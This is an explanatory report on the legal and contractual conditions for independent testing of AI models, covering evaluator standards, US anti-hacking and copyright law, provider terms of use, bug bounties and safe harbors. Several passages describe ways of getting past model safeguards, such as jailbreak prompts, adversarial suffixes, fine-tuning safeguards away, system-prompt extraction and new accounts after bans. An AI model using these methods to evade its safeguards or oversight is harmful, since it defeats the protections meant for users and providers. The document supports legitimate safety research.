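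Dependence may also affect what researchers are willing to say. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on the implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize a team's future access. This would be a chilling effect without a legal threat. It is plausible, but their case notes record no team dropping a finding for this reason, and public documents are unlikely to reveal such a decision.

Law can change who controls access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, comments on draft EU rules that spell out the European Commission's power to obtain access to models. The draft covers model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees, which the institute welcomes because tests through an API can miss some serious risks. But the power would belong to the Commission, so a university would presumably benefit only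 if the Commission chose it to carry out an evaluation.

The EU also has a code of practice whose signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues note that the code does not define appropriate access, so a company and a university in a dispute over access could both cite it.

### A minimum standard for outside evaluators

AEF-1 is an attempt to say what an independent evaluator needs. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote the standard in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which helped develop it, describes five parts:

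- Evaluators need sufficient access and resources. According to Adan and colleagues, this means at least open-ended querying of the model and ideally access to its internals, with enough time and computing power to explore.
- They should minimise conflicts of interest. SecureBio discloses its funding and refuses any payment that depends on the results. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, add that the standard covers recusal, which means standing aside when there is a conflict.
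- They should have analytic autonomy, so that they choose the methods and control the interpretation and presentation of the results.
- They should explain their methods and results. SecureBio reports which version of a model it tested and how long it had access.
- They should protect sensitive information. SecureBio lets developers read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they may not remove results because they are unfavourable.

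AEF-1 imposes a duty of secrecy and protects against the developer's influence, but the forum cannot force a provider to grant access. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all the minimum conditions, and they think few academic evaluations anywhere would. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest, and were limited by money rather than by a provider. Adan and colleagues also object that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting of such standards.

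A university contest sponsored by a provider could probably meet the conditions on money and autonomy if the payment did not depend on the results and the organisers controlled the paper. An uninvited audit would have fewer conflicts of interest but might not get enough access.

### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of a safe harbor, defenders of the checks and people who put access first disagree on six practical questions:

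- How likely is a lawsuit or prosecution over a good-faith test? Supporters of a safe harbor can argue that fear alone stops research. If cases are rare, a provider's promise might be enough to calm that fear, and the need for a new statute would be weaker.
- Do contract terms stop universities from running tests, or do providers mostly tolerate breaches? Defenders of the checks might keep the terms and make exceptions for approved projects. That would leave the provider able to withdraw the exception.
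- Do nationality rules prevent leaks serious enough to justify excluding foreign researchers? A provider's own limits on who may apply can exclude the same people without any export law.
- Does ethics review protect contest entrants and bystanders? A board cannot protect them if it decides that tests of software are outside its remit. If it reviews everything at length, it may delay harmless work.
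- Can a team publish a damaging result and still pay for its next project? Adan and colleagues treat a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource because a provider cannot withdraw it, but the grant still runs out.
- How many evaluations have researchers dropped, narrowed or left unpublished, and which constraint was responsible? Defenders of the checks need a figure of their own, for the leaks and misuse that outside testing has caused.

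## Whether testing a model can bring a lawsuit or prosecution

An American company suing a tester would probably claim breach of its terms of use and violations of two federal statutes. One is the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The other is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), whose section 1201 forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. A claim for breach of terms involves only the company and whoever accepted them. The statutes are more serious because they carry criminal penalties as well as damages, so a prosecutor can bring charges even if the company does not want a case.

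### The anti-hacking law

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish people who break into computers. The provision most relevant to testers makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A first offence normally carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private financial gain. A company can also sue, usually by showing that the access cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

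Most disputes are about what "authorisation" means. If a website's terms of use define it, then anyone who prompts a chatbot in a way the terms forbid may be committing a crime. In 2016 four professors, including Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, and a news publisher sued the government over this issue. Two of the professors, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, planned to create fake employer and job-seeker accounts on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites banned fake accounts, and the professors argued that prosecuting them for breaking such terms would violate the First Amendment. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaking a public website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. Because the professors therefore no longer faced a threat of prosecution, he dismissed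 the case without deciding the constitutional question.

*Sandvig* is the precedent closest to an AI audit, but other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge. *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, carries more weight. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does so only by entering parts of a computer, such as files or folders, that are closed to them. Their reason for looking is irrelevant. This helps red teamers, who use the same interface as other customers and differ mainly in what they ask for. But in a footnote the court left open whether a contract can close off part of a computer, or only a technical barrier can.

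Under these rulings, a researcher who sends forbidden prompts from an account in good standing faces little risk under the CFAA. Automated querying is somewhat riskier. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the analytics company hiQ probably did not violate the CFAA by automatically collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but anyone could see those profiles, whereas using a model usually requires an account. Sending so many requests that the service slows or crashes could also fall under the CFAA's separate provision on damage to computers.

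Jailbreaks are hard to fit into *Van Buren*'s distinction between open and closed files. When a clever prompt gets a model to write a phishing email, the model composes new text, and nobody opens a closed file. A company would have a better argument if the prompt drew out something stored, such as another customer's data or the system prompt (the hidden instructions the company gives its model).

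The legal risk rises sharply once a company has revoked a tester's access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit agreed that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability, but it held a company liable for continuing to collect data after Facebook had formally demanded that it stop and blocked its IP addresses. The same year, in *United States v. Nosal*, the court upheld the conviction of a man whose associates had used a current employee's password to enter his former employer's system after the employer had revoked their access. Researchers who open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's, are closer to these cases than to *Sandvig*. Universities therefore have reason to run tests through accounts they opened themselves and to stop when a provider tells them to.

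Tests of AI agents can also affect people who have no connection with the model's provider. For example, an agent might break into a server whose owner never authorised access. The CFAA's access offence requires intent, which should protect an organiser who tried to keep the agent contained. An organiser who had already seen the agent break into a server and ran it again would have a weaker defence.

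### What federal prosecutors have promised

Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy on the CFAA, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Research qualifies only if its sole purpose is to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, it is designed to avoid harm, and its findings are used mainly to make that type of product, or its users, safer. Prosecutors also should not bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms. One example in the policy is creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, which Mislove and Wilson had planned to do.

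This second promise is more useful for much AI research, because biased or dangerous advice is not usually a security flaw. A jailbreak that exposes other customers' data clearly reveals a security flaw, but one that produces instructions for a pathogen may or may not count as revealing one. The second promise does not depend on the type of research, so it still covers a bias researcher who has only broken the terms. Neither promise covers a researcher who keeps going after a ban and is not looking for a security flaw.

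Neither promise is a defence in court. The department can withdraw the policy, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies.

### The rule against breaking digital locks

Section 1201 forbids circumventing the digital locks, such as passwords and encryption, on copyrighted works. A lock counts only if it "effectively controls access" to the work. Congress wrote the rule in 1998 with piracy in mind. The person injured can sue, and a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss. If each jailbreak attempt counted as an act, 500 contest entrants making 100 attempts each would together owe at least $10 million. A university would probably not pay that much, since a court must waive the damages if a non-profit educational institution proves that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law. The criminal penalties, which apply to wilful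 violations for commercial advantage or private gain, exempt such institutions but not an entrant hoping to win a cash prize.

An early dispute over a music industry contest gave academics reason to worry about section 1201. In 2000 an industry group invited the public to break its digital watermarks. Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues succeeded, but received a letter warning that publishing their methods could expose them to action under the DMCA. They withdrew their paper from a conference in April 2001. After the industry backed down, they presented it that August, and no court ever found that they had broken the law.

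Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner named Jonathan Weiss requested one for research on bias in generative AI models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics that included Longpre wanted it extended to "trustworthiness" research on AI in general, including discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful output. Groups that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that such a broad exemption might cover disc players. A lawyer for other rights holders said at the hearing that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects, an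 exemption would not help, because the Office could not protect anyone from a claim for breach of contract.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, narrowed the request to research on models that companies offer as an online service, because its supporters had not shown a problem with other models. Researchers could already download open models such as Meta's Llama and attack them on their own machines, without needing an account that a company could suspend. She thought the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright. If it did involve copying protected code, she thought all four factors that courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour the researchers. She still recommended refusing the request because she did not think section 1201 was the obstacle to the research.

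Perlmutter's first reason was that the harm came from the platforms' control of their own services. A company can suspend an account, cap the number of requests or change the model halfway through a test, and it could do so just as easily with an exemption in force. She cited the safe harbor paper, which some of the academics asking for the exemption had co-written and which concedes that legal protection alone does not stop account suspensions.

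She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything, and went through their techniques in turn.

- **New and borrowed accounts.** A login system is a typical access control, and hacking through it could violate section 1201. But researchers who open a second account after a ban, or use a colleague's, enter a valid password. Most federal trial courts have held that this is not circumvention, even when the person had no right to use the password.
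- **Automated querying.** A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time, asks users to wait rather than to supply a key. Software that spaces out its requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write it. Perlmutter also thought it unlikely, on thin evidence, that switching between internet addresses was circumvention.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** Companies restrain their models with filters on what goes in and out, with hidden instructions, and with training. None of these asks the user for a password or anything like one, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak goes through the same process as any other prompt. Perlmutter found the nearest thing to real circumvention in adversarial suffixes, strings of seemingly random text that make a model ignore its training, and she doubted that even those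 qualified.
- **Fine-tuning.** Researchers can weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on their own data. One study in the record found that ordinary customers sometimes do this by accident, which suggests that the safeguards do not "effectively control" access.

The evidence of harm was weak too. One jailbreaking study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspension, but it did not attribute this to section 1201 or any other law. Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned repeatedly, opened two more accounts and finished his project, and nothing in the record showed Midjourney threatening him with a section 1201 claim. Perlmutter did not demand a lawsuit or a threatening letter as proof of a chilling effect, but because she doubted that a section 1201 claim would succeed, she thought it significant that the supporters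 had no concrete example.

The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that Perlmutter had to consult, favoured an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research. Its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) nonetheless doubted that section 1201 covered several of the techniques, and asked the Office to say so explicitly if it agreed. Unlike the Office, the NTIA thought jailbreaks that make a model reveal its system prompt could be circumvention, since the company had trained the model to keep that text secret. It also gave more credit than the Office did to researchers who said the law deterred them. It pointed out that breach of contract may cost a researcher less than a violation of section 1201, so the statute could frighten someone who was already breaking the terms.

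As a fallback, the NTIA asked Perlmutter to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some AI research. She refused because that exemption requires researchers to have acquired the device lawfully or to have the operator's permission, and a team attacking a company's online model without permission meets neither condition. She was also uneasy about a right to run tests on other people's servers, because answering large numbers of AI requests costs money.

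The Librarian followed Perlmutter's advice. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the reasoning because the government's copyright experts had written that common red-teaming techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. That is probably more useful to testers than a narrow exemption would have been. Perlmutter warned that an exemption might imply that everything outside it was illegal. But a court could disagree with her, and she repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence she had. A university lawyer can cite her recommendation to show that a jailbreaking contest is a reasonable legal risk, but cannot treat it as permission.

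### The 2027 round

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced ten proposed classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment writer's account of the notice, identifies six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair and two on video games. None of the six concerns AI testing. Petitions closed in August, so unless one of the other four classes covers AI testing, researchers will have to wait for the following round, whose exemptions would normally begin in 2030.

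The Register intends to renew the security research exemption unchanged, including the requirement that defeated the NTIA's fallback. She also plans to renew two exemptions that let academics at non-profit institutions break digital locks to analyse large collections of text and film. Gayed quotes the Office as agreeing that such analysis includes compiling data to train AI models. Academics may therefore have clearer permission under section 1201 to break a lock to build a model than to test someone else's.

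No exemption can fully protect an organiser who hands out tools. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian of Congress has no power over section 1201's separate bans on trafficking in products and services designed for circumvention. A contest that gave entrants a jailbreaking kit would have to rely on Perlmutter's broader point that jailbreaking is not circumvention.

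### Whether companies have sued

The campaigners for the 2024 exemption presented no example of an AI company threatening an academic under section 1201, although one would have helped their case. The safe harbor paper of the same year documents suspended accounts and fear of lawsuits. The campaign and the paper both predate the contests and agent tests of 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave now.

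AI companies have made similar accusations against other opponents. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. Perlmutter called this vague and saw no clear link to section 1201. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued Pathway Medical under the CFAA and section 1201, among other claims. It alleged that Pathway had signed up with someone else's medical professional identification number, then used prompts to extract the system prompt. Pathway was a competitor accused of the two acts that carry the most legal risk, using a false identity and extracting hidden text. A university audit that avoided both would be a much less attractive target for a lawsuit.

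### The cost of a case that fails

A lawsuit can cause most of its harm even if it fails. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, reported that hate speech had spread on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it. In July 2023 X sued, alleging that CCDH had collected posts automatically in breach of X's terms and had used another organisation's login to reach X data held by a monitoring service. X sought tens of millions of dollars, mostly for lost advertising.

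In March 2024, federal judge Charles Breyer in California dismissed X's entire lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), writing that it was about punishing CCDH for its speech. The claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) failed because the losses X described did not come from harm to computers or data. Breyer dismissed the state-law claims, including breach of contract, under a California law that lets defendants get suits over their speech dismissed early and recover their legal fees. X appealed.

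The ruling helps auditors, because an AI company whose sales fall after a critical paper would struggle to count the lost sales as CFAA losses. But it doesn't make borrowed logins safe, because CCDH won on the question of loss, and a company that could show it spent $5,000 repairing its systems would meet that requirement. Not every state has a law like California's, and CCDH still spent eight months defending itself before it won.

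A plaintiff can sometimes achieve its aim just by delaying researchers. In 2008, three MIT students planned to present flaws in Boston's public transport ticketing system at a hackers' conference. The transport authority sued them and MIT under the CFAA, and a judge temporarily barred the talk. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university centre that studied false claims about elections and vaccines, shows how much a long dispute can cost. From 2023 it faced a congressional subpoena and lawsuits accusing it of helping the government censor people. In June 2024 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal costs and was winding the centre down. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said that its founding grants were running out, so legal costs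 may not have been the only problem. The observatory's opponents objected to its politics and had no contract with it, so a promise by the companies it studied not to sue would not have helped. A university testing AI models for political bias could attract similar opponents.

### Who would have to pay

Public universities have a defence that private universities such as Stanford lack. The Eleventh Amendment generally prevents private parties from suing a state for damages in federal court, and courts usually treat a state university as part of the state. The Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that Congress had not validly removed that immunity for copyright claims. A company that sued the University of Michigan for damages under the CFAA or section 1201 would therefore probably lose at the outset. It could still ask the court to order university officials to stop the test, and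 many states allow parties to sue them for breach of contract in state court.

The immunity belongs to the university, so a company can sue the professor personally. Many states pay the defence costs and any damages for employees who acted within the scope of their jobs, usually with exceptions for wilful misconduct. A professor running an approved audit from the university's own accounts should qualify for this protection. The state could argue against paying for a professor who accepted the provider's terms without authority or continued after the university had ordered a stop. Students may not count as employees, and contest entrants from outside the university almost certainly don't.

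A host is not automatically liable for everything an entrant does. The CFAA covers people who conspire to violate it, so a host that tells entrants to get around a provider's ban is much more likely to be liable under it than a host whose entrant breaks into a server against the rules. Negligence is a more likely claim against a host that ignored a danger it knew about. Section 230, a federal law, often protects websites from liability for what their users write, but it may not protect a contest site that displays a false statement about someone if a model running on the host's own account produced the statement.

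A host can reduce the legal risk mainly by getting the provider's written permission, stating which systems entrants may attack, recording who sent which prompt, and cutting off any entrant who goes outside those limits. Written permission also protects the entrants, since an attack the provider has authorised is not unauthorised access.

Some tests can be illegal even with the provider's permission. American law makes it a crime to possess sexual images of children and has no general exception for research. When the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, its staff matched digital fingerprints of the files and relied on a Canadian child protection agency to confirm what the images showed. A public contest to make an image model produce such material could not lawfully use this approach, because the entrants would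 be creating the images.

### British law

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, researchers commit an offence if they use a computer to try to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. The act has no general defence for research, and it defines authorisation by the consent of whoever is entitled to control access, which may give a company's wishes more weight than they have in the United States after *Van Buren*. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a man had sent his former employer a flood of emails. The High Court held that the company's implied consent to receive email did not cover messages meant to overwhelm its system. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about automated queries.

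The Home Office began reviewing the Computer Misuse Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced plans for a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. A defence limited to vulnerabilities might not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice, which the American policy on security research excludes.

### What would settle the question

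An appeals court ruling on whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access or circumvention would do most to settle the American law. Such a ruling will probably come from a dispute between companies, like the OpenEvidence case, because they have the money and the motive to litigate. Academics could instead bring a case like *Sandvig*, asking a court to declare a specific test of a named model lawful. They would have to show a credible threat of prosecution, which is difficult while prosecutors are not bringing such cases.

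The Justice Department could reduce the criminal risk sooner by adding AI safety and bias testing to its definition of protected research, but only legislation would also stop companies from suing. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports Perlmutter's view that legislators or another agency may be better placed than her office to deal with AI research.

University lawyers hold much of the evidence on whether researchers' fear of legal action is proportionate. They know how many demand letters they have received over AI tests, which law each letter cited, what the university spent on its reply and whether the project went ahead. If several universities published this information without names, it could give supporters of an exemption the concrete examples that the Copyright Office found missing in 2024, or show that such letters are rare.

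## What AI companies' terms forbid and what a university can sign

A researcher who breaks a provider's terms is probably not committing a crime, but the provider can close the account and may have a claim for breach of contract. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, studied how much ordinary research such terms rule out. In November 2025 they collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They began by listing every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed. They then looked for matching clauses in the other four sets, added any that Anthropic's lacked, and sorted them all into 15 categories. Google's rules were harder to assemble because Google spreads them over several documents and it was not obvious which applied to which product.

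These are the categories that matter most to people who test models. "No" means that the researchers recorded no clause in that category.

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks on computers or networks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weapons development | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Privacy and identity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
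| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Policing, surveillance and censorship | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Categories covered, out of 15 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to score highly because the categories came from their own terms. xAI's low score does not make it the safest provider to test, since one broad clause can forbid as much as several narrow ones. All five sets of terms cover abuse of the platform, which often includes breaching safeguards and getting around bans.

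### Clauses that affect ordinary research

OpenAI's terms forbid use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", which may cause trouble for security researchers. Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to request that review. They think projects with military funding may therefore have to avoid OpenAI's models. They also think funders would have to keep up with every provider's terms to know which projects they could support.

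OpenAI also forbids using traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, classifying people by their social behaviour, and inferring emotions at work or in education. The wording closely follows the EU AI Act's list of banned practices. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but the clauses that Davidson and colleagues quote do not. A computational social scientist who uses a model to estimate personality from public posts could therefore comply with European law but breach the contract.

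Psychology studies can conflict with AI companies' rules on deception. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict passing off a chatbot as a person, and Anthropic also bans manipulative techniques that impair decision-making. Those rules would cover the comments that University of Zurich researchers posted on Reddit without disclosing that AI wrote them. They could also cover a laboratory study in which volunteers agree to be deceived and then try to tell a model's answers from a person's.

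The study covers only five providers' terms in a single month, though the researchers found no changes by January 2026. They interviewed nobody, so they cannot show that a clause stopped a project, and they suggest interviewing affected researchers next.

They propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to every provider's terms. It would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with appropriate ethical oversight. They suggest modelling it on existing academic licences for commercial software and datasets. A contracts office could approve a standard text once and reuse it. However, red teamers might have trouble meeting the oversight condition, because a jailbreaking test with no human subjects may not have ethics approval.

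### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, applies to everyone who prompts the company's models, including API customers. It forbids jailbreaks and other deliberate attempts to get around safeguards unless Anthropic has authorised them in advance, but it does not specify who at Anthropic can give permission or in what form. An exception for security research covers people who use Anthropic's models to test systems that they own or have permission to attack, but it applies to the rules on hacking, not to the ban on jailbreaks.

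OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". API customers accept a different contract, the OpenAI Services Agreement, whose May 2025 version has the same ban. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records a further update to the agreement in December 2025. Neither the Terms of Use nor the May 2025 agreement repeats the safe harbor for academic safety research that OpenAI announced in 2024, so a university lawyer who read only those documents would not know it existed. Google's prohibited-use policy, as revised in December 2024, let Google decide whether to make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds.

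Restrictions on what a team may do with a model's answers are more of a problem than restrictions on benchmarking, which neither OpenAI's terms nor Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids by name. ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* quotes the clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that bans using the service to train competing AI models. The Usage Policy goes further and bans using outputs to train any AI model without authorisation. OpenAI's agreement lets customers train classifiers on its models' answers if they don't distribute the classifiers. A contest's organisers might well want to train a detector of harmful answers on their data and give it away. They would need permission under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's classifier exception would not cover a detector they gave away, so they would have to argue that it does not compete with OpenAI's products.

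Two other clauses in OpenAI's agreement could cause problems for contests. Customers may not transfer API keys to third parties, which would interfere with the safe harbor paper's proposal that universities give researchers traceable keys. Neither side may put the other's name on its website without written permission. Read literally, this clause would stop a university from listing OpenAI on a contest page. Public leaderboards routinely name OpenAI, so the company evidently does not enforce the clause that way, but a university's contracts office has to follow the wording.

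Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are worse for critics because they forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms", which a damning audit might well do. They also allow Anthropic to train its models on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. Red-team prompts are especially likely to be flagged, so a private set of test questions could end up in the training data. OpenAI's agreement with API customers bars it from using their content to develop its services unless they agree. Most audits are automated and need an API key, and Anthropic's consumer terms don't apply to API use.

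Anthropic and OpenAI both have wide powers to suspend access. Anthropic can restrict or end access if it suspects a violation of its Usage Policy. In its commercial terms, according to ConductAtlas, the test is what Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines". OpenAI can suspend ChatGPT users who have broken no rule if it determines that their use could harm anyone, though they can appeal to its support team. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn API customers first and to restore access once they have fixed the problem, but this slight extra protection does not help much if the problem is the research itself.

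### One click, and who owes what

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the API customer pay for third-party claims related to its prompts, the model's answers or any use that violates the agreement. It limits most liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the limit does not apply to this indemnity. A university that had spent $3,000 on a contest could therefore face a bill many times larger if the contest site displayed a false accusation and the person accused sued OpenAI. The limit also does not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that this includes a deliberate jailbreak.

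In return, OpenAI indemnifies API customers against claims that the model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), however, customers lose this protection if they disable or ignore relevant safety features, which is most of what entrants in a red-teaming contest do.

Many public universities cannot lawfully give such an indemnity. Under section 35-154 of Arizona's statutes, for example, any obligation against the state beyond what the legislature has funded is void, no official can ratify it afterwards, and whoever incurred it is personally liable. Arizona's public universities generally treat an open-ended indemnity as such an obligation. If a professor at Arizona State clicked "I agree" for the university, the indemnity would probably not bind the university, but the professor might well be liable. By clicking, the professor would also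 have told OpenAI that they had authority to accept. Arizona State's rule against accepting another state's law is a second obstacle, because OpenAI's agreement applies California law. The agreement also sends most disputes to arbitration and the rest to the courts of San Francisco.

ChatGPT's terms are easier for a public body to accept than those for the API. They require organisations to indemnify OpenAI only "to the extent permitted by law", and Arizona law may not permit a public body to do so at all. The May 2025 agreement for API customers leaves those words out of its indemnity, although most testers need the API.

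A personal account does not fully separate the researcher from the university. If the researcher signs up with a university email address, OpenAI may move the account into the university's business account. The university's administrators could then read the transcripts or cut off access.

Arizona State's contracts office can avoid these problems by getting the terms changed before anyone accepts them. Under OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form overrides the standard text, but any terms on the customer's purchase order are void. The office would therefore ask OpenAI to state in the order form that the university gives no indemnity, or gives one only as far as Arizona law allows. A common compromise on choice of law is to delete the clause without replacing it, which leaves open which law applies until there is a dispute.

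A signed order form is also unaffected by most later changes to the standard terms, which helps an evaluation platform that has to run for years. Orders placed through OpenAI's website don't get this protection.

A department that wants $3,000 of API access has little bargaining power, but a university buying chat accounts for 40,000 students has much more and could ask for research terms in the same negotiation. It is hard to tell whether any university has done this, because OpenAI's agreement also forbids public statements about the contract without permission.

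A standard clause in federal contracts makes indemnities in click-through terms unenforceable against the government, so it does not have to negotiate every one. But federal buyers still have to accept many of the limits on use. Anthropic's terms for them ban reverse engineering and building competing products, and OpenAI's agreement on the federal purchasing schedule has similar bans. Anthropic's Usage Policy allows the company to tailor its restrictions for some government customers, but it has no similar provision for universities.

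### Ways to get permission

A university can test a commercial model through an ordinary account or through one of several routes that involve more contact with the provider.

| Route | Who approves | What the tester may publish | How access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | The university's authorised signatory; the provider does not review the project | OpenAI's customers own the answers they receive, subject to its publication policy | The provider suspends the account |
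| Researcher access programme | The provider, on application | Often unclear, as commercial programmes tend not to disclose their rules | The credits run out or the provider rejects a new application |
| Bug bounty | The provider, which sets the targets and sometimes picks the testers | Findings, on agreed timing; some bounties require secrecy | The provider closes or narrows the programme |
| Vetted cyber or biology access | The provider, under the programme's own criteria | Anthropic's Usage Policy has no separate rule | The provider suspends access |
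| Negotiated contract | The provider and the university | Whatever the contract allows | On the terms in the contract |

Researcher access programmes mainly provide free credits, which do not by themselves permit jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues called these programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access. A Stanford HAI policy brief on their study described researchers who either waited for approval from programmes that did not respond or risked losing their accounts by going ahead without it.

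Bug bounties give clearer permission, but for a narrower task. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which protects testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Anthropic asks researchers to do no more than they need to prove the vulnerability exists. It supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. A study of how often a model gives dangerous medical advice would not easily fit the policy's definition of protected testing.

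Some bounties pay for jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first approved tester who could get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten biology safety questions with a single universal jailbreak. Testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a contest with a biology category could not have used this bounty and published its results freely.

Anthropic runs two vetted programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved users get access with "adjusted safeguards", so the model is less likely to refuse legitimate work on topics such as malware or viruses. This is useful for measuring what the model can do, but less useful for testing the safeguards themselves, because the public doesn't get the adjusted version.

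Testers get the most access by negotiating it with the provider, but providers rarely grant it to university teams. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit METR among its outside evaluators. OpenAI has a network of outside red teamers that individual academics can apply to join, but its members are closer to contractors than to independent evaluators. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions the work, decides who does it, and may use some members for as little as five to ten hours a year.

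For the hypothetical contest, the practical choice is an ordinary account with written authorisation from each provider, such as OpenAI. In its letter, the provider should name the contest and its dates, permit the attacks that entrants will try, and agree not to treat them as a breach of its terms. It should also name a person to call if an automated system blocks the account during the event.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

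In January 2026, HackerOne launched a safe harbor for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Because HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, it could spread a standard permission much faster than researchers could negotiate one.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. It exempts the research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis" and promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The statement defines good-faith research to include looking for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it can cover bias and dangerous advice as well as security flaws.

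To qualify for the safe harbor, a university must still report the research to the company while the programme is active, avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. The safe harbor covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A team that attacks a hospital's chatbot with the hospital's permission therefore gets no protection from the provider whose model runs the chatbot, unless that provider has adopted the safe harbor too.

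The statement provides most of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. It does not mention account suspension, the risk their technical safe harbor was meant to address, so a company could comply with the statement and still let its automated systems close a tester's account.

HackerOne's AI safe harbor is fairly hard for a company to withdraw. Once a company has switched it on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, and under HackerOne's guidance, companies may not remove protection retroactively or decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. But companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne enables its older one for security research by default in new programmes.

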